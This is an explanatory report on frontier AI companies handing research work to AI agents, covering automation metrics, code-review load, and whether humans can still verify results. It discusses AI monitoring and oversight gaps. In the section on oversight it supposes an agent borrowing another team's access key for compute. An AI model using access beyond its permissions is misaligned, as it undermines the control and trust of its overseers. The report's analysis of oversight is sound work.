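# AI companies' delegation of their work to AI models, and whether developers can still verify it

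## What does it mean to hand AI research to AI models and to verify the result?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work of building and improving AI systems. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable systems (frontier models), now give a large part of the work to the models. According to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), models write and run code, carry out experiments and, in some projects, test their own ideas, while people set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This arrangement depends on people being able to tell whether research is right when they did not do it themselves.

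Definitions of AI R&D automation vary. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) includes any use of AI that speeds up progress in AI R&D, so a chatbot that helps a researcher look up a command would qualify. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for AI that carries out parts of the research process. It also includes research on safety and security, whereas CSET's definition covers only work that improves capabilities. Delegation means giving AI models work that company staff used to do, which is narrower than CSET's definition of automation.

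### How a frontier model is made

A language model begins as an untrained network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, a computing cluster runs the network over a vast collection of text and adjusts the parameters slightly at each step to improve its predictions of what comes next. *Understanding AI*, an online introduction, says that collecting and cleaning this text is much more complex than scraping websites, because poor text produces poor predictions. In post-training, engineers train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks where a score rewards success. They test the model before release and often go back to an earlier step.

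The most detailed public list of the work behind all this is in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI, and O\*NET is a US database that economists use to break about 1,000 occupations into tasks. O\*NET's entry for computer researchers is too coarse to show which parts of the job AI has taken over, so Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI drew up more than sixty tasks specific to frontier AI companies. They sorted these into six phases:

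- Decide: choose which questions and projects to pursue.
- Design: plan an experiment that could answer the question.
- Build: write the code and assemble the data.
- Run: carry out the training or the test, which includes catching problems in progress, keeping the cluster healthy and keeping released models online.
- Analyse: work out what the results mean.
- Communicate: tell colleagues what happened.

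Much of this work ends up as code in a company's shared codebase. An engineer who wants to change the codebase opens a pull request, a proposal that shows the new lines against the old ones. Automated tests run on the proposal, and a reviewer may read it. If the company accepts the change, it merges it into the codebase, and everyone else's experiments may then depend on it.

An AI agent can open a pull request too. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Its transcript is the full record of what it was asked, what it wrote and what it did in one session.

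Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company came to delegate work to AI models. In 2021 its staff wrote their code themselves, as at any other technology company. From 2023 they asked early chatbots for short snippets and copied the output into a text editor. Coding agents that could edit whole files arrived in 2025. Agents then began to run code as well as write it, so they could see an error, fix it and try again without human help. By 2026 agents could hand hours of work to other agents.

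### Carrying out, reviewing and deciding

A company can hand some kinds of work to agents and keep others for people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the work into execution, review and decision-making. Execution includes writing research code, filtering training data and supplying the scores that guide post-training. Review covers watching agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their plans and results. Decision-making consists of direction-setting, which is choosing questions and experiments, and authorisation, which is approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse, such as starting a costly training run, releasing a model or loosening the controls on agents.

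The three functions can be handed over separately. Agents might write all the code at a company where people read every line, or write and review it while people only approve releases. Pistillo and colleagues judge decision-making the least advanced of the three. They also distinguish an agent's capability to do a job from its authority to do it, and consider the handover complete only when agents have both for all three functions. Capability comes from training, but the company grants authority, and it can withhold it from a very capable agent or give it to one that is not ready.

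In practice, executing and deciding are hard to separate. Anthropic reports that its staff give its model, Claude, a goal and no longer need to specify the method. An agent that picks the method makes dozens of small decisions, such as which data to use or when to stop a test, and most are too minor to submit for approval.

Epoch AI rates how automated a task is on a scale from 0 to 5. Later reports write these automation levels as AL0 to AL5.

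| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Adds nothing | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | Work as they did before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the calls and join the pieces together |
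| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Most of the present argument concerns AL3 and AL4. A researcher might want to know why a model has become worse at long multiplication. At AL3, the researcher asks an agent for a script that sorts the wrong answers by type, suspects from the output that the problem is with carried digits, asks for a second test and draws the conclusion. At AL4, the researcher asks the agent to find the cause and propose a fix, returns the next morning to a report and a pull request, asks for one more test and then approves. The AL3 researcher sees each intermediate result and has to understand it to continue. At AL4, understanding those results takes separate effort, which the researcher can skip.

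Epoch AI describes its ratings as subjective and its list as a first attempt. The scale is also limited as a guide to verification because it records who does the work but not how well anyone checks it. A task rates AL4 whether the supervisor spends a day or ten seconds reviewing the agent's output before approving it. Epoch AI also points out that some tasks could disappear. Agents may not need to write a memo of key takeaways if they can pass findings to each other in some other way, though people often rely on that memo to learn what was done.

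### One change, from idea to trained model

A hypothetical example shows when the checks happen. Suppose a company's data filter, the program that selects web pages for training, throws out too many pages with tables and equations. An AI agent notices the pattern while sorting a model's wrong answers to engineering questions. It proposes a new filter, a small model that scores each page for usefulness and keeps the high scorers. A research lead then has to decide whether the idea is worth the computing time. Stopping at this point wastes the least work and computing time, and the lead can judge the proposal with only a page of argument and some knowledge of the field.

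The agent then designs a test in which it will train two small models that differ only in the filter and give both the same engineering exam. A person can check this plan before the test runs, for instance by asking whether both models will train on the same amount of text. Next the agent builds the filter and opens a pull request. A reviewer can read the code, and can also do a simpler check by looking at a hundred pages that the filter kept and a hundred that it rejected.

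The agent trains both models overnight. One run crashes and the agent restarts it. Someone could inspect the log to check that the restart used the right version of the filter, since the wrong one would spoil the comparison. By morning the model with the new filter has the higher score. The agent analyses the numbers, concludes that the filter works and tells the lead in a short summary.

Now suppose the conclusion is wrong because several websites publish the exam and its answers in tables. The old filter rejected those pages, but the new one keeps them, so the second model was trained on the answers. The code has no bug and the agent followed its instructions. A person could still catch the error by searching the training text for the exam questions or giving both models a fresh exam, but would have to think of doing so.

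If nobody does, the lead approves the filter for the next large training run, along with many other changes. Staff can test the finished model and may find it weaker at engineering than they expected from the experiment. By then they can hardly separate the filter's effect from that of the other changes, and removing the filter means training the model again.

The company then uses the finished model internally, where it may write the next filter. AISI describes the resulting feedback loop, in which more capable AI can do more research, and the research can produce more capable AI. Once the loop needs no people, it is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic defines this as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says it has not happened and is not inevitable. OpenAI uses the term a little more loosely, Pistillo and colleagues note,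 allowing for a weaker form in which people remain involved.

The term doesn't imply any particular speed. An "intelligence explosion" is a further prediction, which GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. The faulty filter could go wrong in this way without such rapid progress, even at a company where people still make every major decision.

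### Four things called oversight

People in the field use "oversight" to mean at least four activities, most of which would not have caught the bad filter.

Verification means reliably establishing that a piece of work is correct and does what its makers intended. A colleague can verify the agent's claim by giving both models a new exam, and will find that the claim is false without reading the code or knowing how the filter scores a page.

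Code review means reading a proposed change before it is merged to judge whether it is correct and understood. In the example, a careful reviewer reads every line and approves the change, and is right about the code, but the fault is in the data.

Monitoring checks the agent's behaviour. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), companies typically have one frontier model review another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. Such a monitor would find nothing to flag here, because the agent hid nothing and used only the machines it had permission to use. If instead the filter were sound but the agent had borrowed another team's access key to get its computing time, the result would pass any exam, but the monitor should raise an alarm.

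Comprehension is the ability of the person responsible for a piece of work to explain what it does, why its makers built it that way and how it can fail. A researcher might understand such filters well enough to lecture on leaked exam answers, yet never check whether this one lets any through. A lead may also have a properly verified result without knowing why it is true, and will be poorly prepared when the web changes and the filter stops working.

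Published definitions draw on different parts of this list. For Chan and colleagues, people have oversight of AI R&D to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it, so approving a change one cannot follow falls short. For AISI, oversight is the ability to track what agents are doing and to understand an incident afterwards, which is closer to monitoring. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures the amount of research that AI performs separately from the oversight of agents, which it describes as the company's ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do on its systems. Pistillo and colleagues use review to cover both monitoring and quality checks, and note that public data exist mainly for monitoring. A company could therefore truthfully report that it oversees nearly all its agents' activity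 without saying whether anyone has checked that the agents' filters work.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. They treat capacity, meaning the expertise, working hours and tools available for oversight, separately, because a company with plenty of capacity may still skip checks to save time or money. They leave open how much oversight is enough, since people disagree about how much money and speed to give up for it. They examine what would widen or narrow the gap and propose metrics for tracking it.

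Delegating AI research to AI models could make the results easier or harder to verify. Agents that write code free researchers to spend more time checking it, and they leave logs and reasoning text that no human colleague would produce. A company can also watch an agent continuously, which employees would not accept. More capable models may also make fewer mistakes than people do. But agents produce far more code and experiments to review, possibly at a company that now employs fewer researchers. Those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors, and some results may rest on mathematics they do not know. Faster progress would also make each decision more consequential. And researchers could spend the time they save on advancing capabilities instead of checking work, which would create more to oversee.

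Chan and colleagues offer a hopeful comparison with programming languages. Developers once wrote programs in assembly, instructions close to the machine's own. They now write in higher-level languages and rely on a compiler to translate. The software is more complex but still behaves roughly as they intend, and compiler bugs are rare, if sometimes subtle. The comparison is fair when the request is exact, because a compiler translates a program whose meaning the language has already fixed. The research lead who let the agent test its new filter had not defined "better", so the agent took it to mean a higher score on one exam.

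## How much of the companies' work do the models do?

By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, and agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for almost six hours for every hour that a person worked. In April Google put AI's share of its new code at 75%. The companies publish these figures voluntarily, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that each uses its own metrics. Most of the figures measure the volume of work, and fewer show whether agents can finish a job without help or who chose the job.

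### Anthropic's merged code

Anthropic counts the lines it merges into its codebase and estimates how many of them Claude wrote. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a research preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic reports that it was above 80% in May 2026, and a later company statement, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, puts it above 90% in November. Anthropic considers the May figure conservative because its attribution system has gaps and the lines not credited to Claude include some that no person typed, such as automatically generated code.

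The company's leaders began citing 90% much earlier. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, several articles reported him saying that this was already true at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts the articles as a reasonable summary of his words but disputes the claim.

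The share of code that models write depends partly on what counts as code. Anthropic has since explained that its leaders' estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code, which the count of merged lines leaves out. A researcher might have a model write fifty lines to plot one result and delete them the same afternoon. Such scripts are easy to delegate, so including them probably raises the share. Anthropic reported passing 90% of merged lines about twenty months after Amodei's prediction. The measure that includes scripts matters too, because a mistake in a plotting script can mislead whoever reads the plot, and a reviewer may never see a script that nobody proposes to merge.

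Anthropic also says that its engineers now produce eight times as much code, but it gives two baselines. The introduction to *When AI builds itself* compares current output with that of 2021–2025, while the body compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. The baselines are not equivalent, because output per engineer stayed constant until 2024 and began to climb in 2025. The comparison with 2024 is more exact because it specifies the unit, lines merged per engineer per day.

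Together, the two statistics seem to conflict with Anthropic's statement that its engineers now mostly direct and review code instead of typing it. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all of them written without Claude. In the second quarter of 2026, the same engineer would merge about 800 a day. If Claude wrote 80% of those, the other 160 would still exceed the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Much of that remainder is probably automatically generated code, or code by Claude that the attribution system missed.

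### From more code to more progress

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity over quality. In March 2026 it asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with the model Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. The company expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

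Even a fourfold productivity gain would be remarkable, as Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress in this way would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. The post disputes this if "productivity" means how fast researchers do their work. It guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough, and reads a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring about eightfold. If the post's guess is right, staff who really worked four times as fast would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace of progress, so either the employees overestimated their gains or the company underestimated how much those gains speed up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives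 a related estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate.

A commenter on the Redwood Research post has a more basic objection, that the fraction of work AI does is a poor measure because having AI changes which work a company takes on. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that made a class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic lists the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so they add to Claude's share of the code without replacing work that people would have done.

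### Work that Claude leads

Line counts don't measure how closely people direct the work, so in September 2026 Anthropic published ratings of its work on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that, by these ratings, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level AL4, one level below full autonomy. Pistillo and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

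Going by these numbers, Claude did large chunks of roughly two-thirds of the work under close human direction, and people did most of the work themselves in less than a tenth. The growth of the AL4 share matters most for verification, because at that level supervisors can skip the intermediate results.

A percentage of "work" also depends on how one weighs each task. Choosing next year's research programme might take an afternoon, while fixing a thousand small bugs might take months. An average can also hide large differences between areas of research. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people could remain involved in most of a company's research while agents lead every task in one line of it. If that line were data filtering, agents could propose, test and analyse each new filter, and the company-wide average would barely change.

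About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August, according to a company figure that Pistillo and colleagues quote. The figure gives a sense of scale but is hard to interpret alone, because the agents could have been working on thousands of separate projects or on a few hundred, with about a hundred agents on each.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, measured by how long the agents ran. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. On 18 November OpenAI published a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), from which Pistillo and colleagues take a figure of 5.7.

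An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, so the ratio of 3.1 means 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates. The total includes subagents, which other agents start. Several agents can run at once, so the ratio doesn't mean that a single agent did three days of research in one. If a researcher runs four agents on the same bug for two hours each and keeps only the best answer, OpenAI's total rises by a full agent-workday.

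Spending grew even faster. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent usage used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The programmer Simon Willison describes a chart in the September post that shows median spending near zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. At the 90th percentile, it was more than $7,000 a day. By November, the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

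Researchers at the 90th percentile spent more than eleven times as much as the median researcher, so a minority may account for most of the agents' running time, and a typical researcher could be well below the average agent-workday ratio of 3.1. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Its metrics cover most but not all agent use.

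### How often agents succeed

OpenAI considers success rates a potentially more useful measure than code volume, though harder to develop and validate. It uses an AI classifier to label each task that researchers give to agents as a success or failure, and to group the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Between January and July 2026, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. But over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group still involved at least one human intervention.

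The November results differ widely by kind of work. Udinmwen reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). Knowing that agents have taken over "coding" or "monitoring" at a company is therefore a weak guide to how far to trust a given piece of work.

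By Anthropic's measure, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction, whereas OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a researcher stepped in.

In both cases an AI model decides whether the work succeeded. OpenAI also leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may well include the research that is hardest to verify. Researchers choose what to delegate, and success rates will look better if they keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail.

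Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, and it treats this as evidence that Claude's code works. Corrections would become rarer if the code improved, but also if staff checked it less closely, because people can correct only the mistakes they notice. The agent in the earlier example did everything the research lead asked, but its data filter let exam answers into the training text. The lead corrected nothing, and a judge reading the session might well have recorded a success.

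### Google's new code

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced on 22 April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives earlier figures of 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. Engineers review and approve this code. Google has not specified whether the percentage counts lines, accepted suggestions or whole changes. It also covers the entire company, where many engineers work on products other than AI models.

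Such statistics can vary greatly with their wording. EconoTimes cites Google's number alongside a Sonar survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated how much of the code they contributed in 2025 was code that AI had "generated or significantly assisted". Their average estimate was 42%. That might include a function that an engineer wrote by hand and then asked a model to tidy up, which Google might not count.

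Google has published less about the automation of AI research in particular. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on one of its current models, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that some components of that work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of the Gemini models at Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links it to the company's faster launch schedule. Kavukcuoglu's remark conflicts less with the October finding than it seems to, because the article describes AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors, which falls well short of fully autonomous self-improvement.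 Faster launches also needn't mean faster research, because a company can release smaller improvements more often.

Kavukcuoglu also said that agents control part of Google DeepMind's computing budget and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*; Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*). Faisal adds that the agents decide which experiments to run. The company hasn't disclosed how much computing they control, and whether this is a minor convenience or a substantial transfer of decision-making depends largely on that amount.

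### Why the figures do not compare

The companies' latest figures have little in common, and each could rise without the company delegating any more work.

| Latest figure | What the company counts | What could raise it without more delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, over 90% (November 2026) | Merged code that Claude wrote | Longer code for the same job, or fewer gaps in attribution |
| Anthropic, 26% (August 2026) | AI R&D work that Claude leads | A looser reading of "leads" |
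| OpenAI, 5.7 (November 2026) | Workdays of agent running time per human workday | More agents on the same task |
| OpenAI, 46% (November 2026) | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish without help | An easier mix of tasks |
| Google, 75% (April 2026) | New code that AI generates and engineers approve | A broader definition of "generates" |

No one can rank the companies from this table, because the figures measure different things. Anthropic's 90% covers merged lines at an AI company, while Google's 75% covers an unspecified unit at a much larger and more varied business. Neither figure can be converted into OpenAI's agent-workdays, because an agent might run all day to change one line or write thousands of lines in minutes.

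Code share also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. An increase from 5% to 80% marks a real change in how engineers spend their days, but above 90% the share can rise by less than ten points. A company whose engineers specify and read every change could switch to agents that pick their own projects and approve each other's work, while its reported share rose only from 95% to 97%. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that such metrics have already reached their limit or soon will.

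Ratios of agent time to human time have no such upper limit, but a single project can inflate them. OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to finish the text the agents generated. If every agent ran throughout, the project used about 110,000 agent-workdays. That could raise a company's ratio considerably that month, even if people still made all the same decisions themselves.

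The companies acknowledge much of this. OpenAI says the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because its relationship to research progress is uncertain. It gives a similar warning about the number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August 2026. The company's computing power had also grown considerably, so the record was not due to agents alone.

### What people still do

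OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produced into the six phases of research on Epoch AI's list. Agent use grew in every phase between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January and kept growing, while use for technical help and for monitoring runs also increased notably. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total.

Deciding what to work on is still mainly a human job. OpenAI says that its people also choose whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic sees choosing problems and recognising dead ends as a human advantage for now. The small amount of planning text that models produce is weaker evidence of human control over these decisions than it seems, because a decision can be very short. An agent that writes 10,000 lines of code and then recommends the second of two designs has produced almost no planning text,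 but its recommendation may determine what the team does next.

When models design experiments, people often supply the question and the measure of success. In April 2026 Anthropic asked agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored solutions by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Their result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic runs in its products. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which made it possible to compare the agents' many attempts by a single number, a measure that much research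 lacks.

AI companies have delegated building to models more than any other kind of work. Engineers at Anthropic direct and review code that Claude writes, although people look at only a small part of what agents do. Agents also produce training data and supply some of the grades used in training. Models can far outperform people when the goal is precise. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the faster code must still pass fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the size of these gains depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

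Agents now also do much of the work of watching experiments for crashes and tracing the causes, which used to take long hours. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. The engineer still had to notice that the problem deserved attention and give Claude access.

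Analysis requires more judgement, and Anthropic has tried to measure how good its models' judgement is. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed each model the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with what the researcher had done. It preferred the answer from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the answer from Claude Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, 64% of the time. The test favoured the models because the researchers had chosen badly at these moments. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A person with good judgement could therefore still add a lot, at least in early 2026.

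Researchers also seem to be asking each other for help less often. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined. One Anthropic employee described each question asked of Claude instead of a colleague as "a lost bid for human collaboration". These conversations may also have been an informal check on the research, since a colleague who helps with a broken script may also question the choice of data.

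As agents take over more tasks, the tasks left to humans increasingly limit how fast the work gets done. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, according to a company figure cited by Pistillo and colleagues. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. At Anthropic, one of those tasks, human code review, has already become a bottleneck because agents and engineers now produce so much code.

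## Is human review keeping up with the volume?

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a process brings limited gains, because the parts that stay slow come to take up most of the time. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and people spend 20 of them checking the work. If agents take over the other 80 hours of work and do it ten times faster, that part takes 8 hours and the whole project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the agents worked instantly, the 20 hours of checking would remain, so the project could be at most five times faster. By Amdahl's law, if checking takes a fraction c of the original time and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (c + (1 − c)/s) times faster.

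The law helps explain why a company that automates its research will want to shorten the checks or delegate them too. Cutting the checking from 20 hours to 10 would shorten the project by a tenth without agents, but by more than a third with them, from 28 hours to 18. Pistillo and colleagues argue that competition makes such savings harder to refuse, because AI companies expect an early lead to grow into a lasting one.

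Faster projects also mean more projects to check. At 20 hours per check, a full-time reviewer can check five projects in the time that one used to take. If the company's agents can build fifty in that time, the company needs ten reviewers or has to let some of the work through unchecked.

Anthropic seems to be in roughly this position. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast Claude would make such a session only 1.25 times as fast, whereas removing the wait would make it five times as fast. The study reports that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Many now spend time on "meta-work", such as building tools that show what their agents are doing. The median employee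 spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Waiting time is only a rough sign of a shortage of reviewers, because an agent may be waiting for its next task while the engineer sleeps rather than for someone to check its work. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Anthropic's study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does little harm unless managers try to fix the idleness by removing the human step.

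### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on how more code affects review comes from an ordinary software business. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within twelve months. The company let the researchers analyse 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

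Because developers began using AI at different times, the researchers could compare each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. The researchers estimate that adopting AI, and using it as much as the average adopter had by April 2026, raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. Actual output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09, because everyone's output also climbed in early 2026. The researchers cannot tell how much of that shared rise was due to AI.

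| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5, so the average load per reviewer doubled. Reviewers absorbed most of the increase by approving more changes without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

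The number of pull requests without human review has grown faster than the percentage. Before the target, 11 of every 100 pull requests that developers opened had no human review. By April 2026, developers were opening about 310 for every 100 they had opened before, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. That is about a ninefold increase, even though people were also reviewing more pull requests than before. Late in the study, the company also began letting AI tools approve some changes on their own.

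Even so, the researchers found no sudden drop in quality. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, more slowly than pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. Reviewers may have skipped changes that didn't need their attention, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught.

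Reverts are a coarse measure, though, because someone must notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo the change rather than patch it. Nobody would have reverted the data filter in the earlier example, because the exam scores made it look like a success. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cover a short period and miss many defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. They also see the company as a best case for AI tools, since it didn't limit spending and had many new codebases, where the gains were largest.

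The study compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review, but they needed no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. AI-written code seems to need at least as much of a reviewer's time as other code, so a company cannot count on quicker reviews to make up for the volume.

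### More code than software

If people are holding back changes until they have checked them, the amount of finished software should grow more slowly than the amount of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the most widely used site for sharing code. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool, and matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing new users with current non-users would have been less reliable, because many apparent non-users probably had AI tools that the records didn't show.

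Adopting the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (small bundles of saved changes) by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions for others to use) rose by only 30%. The contrast was greater for agents that work alongside a developer, which increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. A 741% increase means 8.4 times as many lines, close to the eightfold growth in merged code that Anthropic reports for its own engineers.

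The study explains the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. How much the extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so more code helps little unless people also put in more effort. As in Amdahl's law, even unlimited code would raise final output by only a finite amount if human effort stayed the same.

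Human review could cause this, but the estimates don't separate it from the other human stages. Developers might also lack good ideas for new products, or put more changes into each release. Demand may be limited too. The researchers found that the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces rose, but people's total use of them did not.

The slowdown between code and release is partly reassuring, since we would expect it if people still filtered the output. The slowdown may be weaker inside an AI company. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, and a researcher can run an agent's new training script the same afternoon without releasing anything, so a mistake passes through fewer stages before it affects the next experiment.

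### Review in open-source AI projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) provides evidence closer to AI research. It mainly proposes oral examinations for the people responsible for a piece of research, but it also measures review in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026.

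The researchers identified AI-written changes by the marks that some tools leave, such as a "generated with" line, a bot's account name or a standard prefix on a code branch's name. By the second quarter of 2026, they found these marks in about 17% of pull requests. The true share must be higher, because many tools leave no mark and developers can remove the marks that others leave. The "non-AI" group therefore includes some AI-written changes.

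People continued to review most changes. The researchers counted a merged change as reviewed if someone other than its author had submitted a review within eight weeks. The review rate for changes with no detected AI was 77–78% in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026. The rate for changes with detected AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests, so a few very busy projects may account for it.

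Comments per line of code fell much further. In early 2024, reviewers left about four per thousand lines on the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on changes without detected AI and 1.4 on changes with it.

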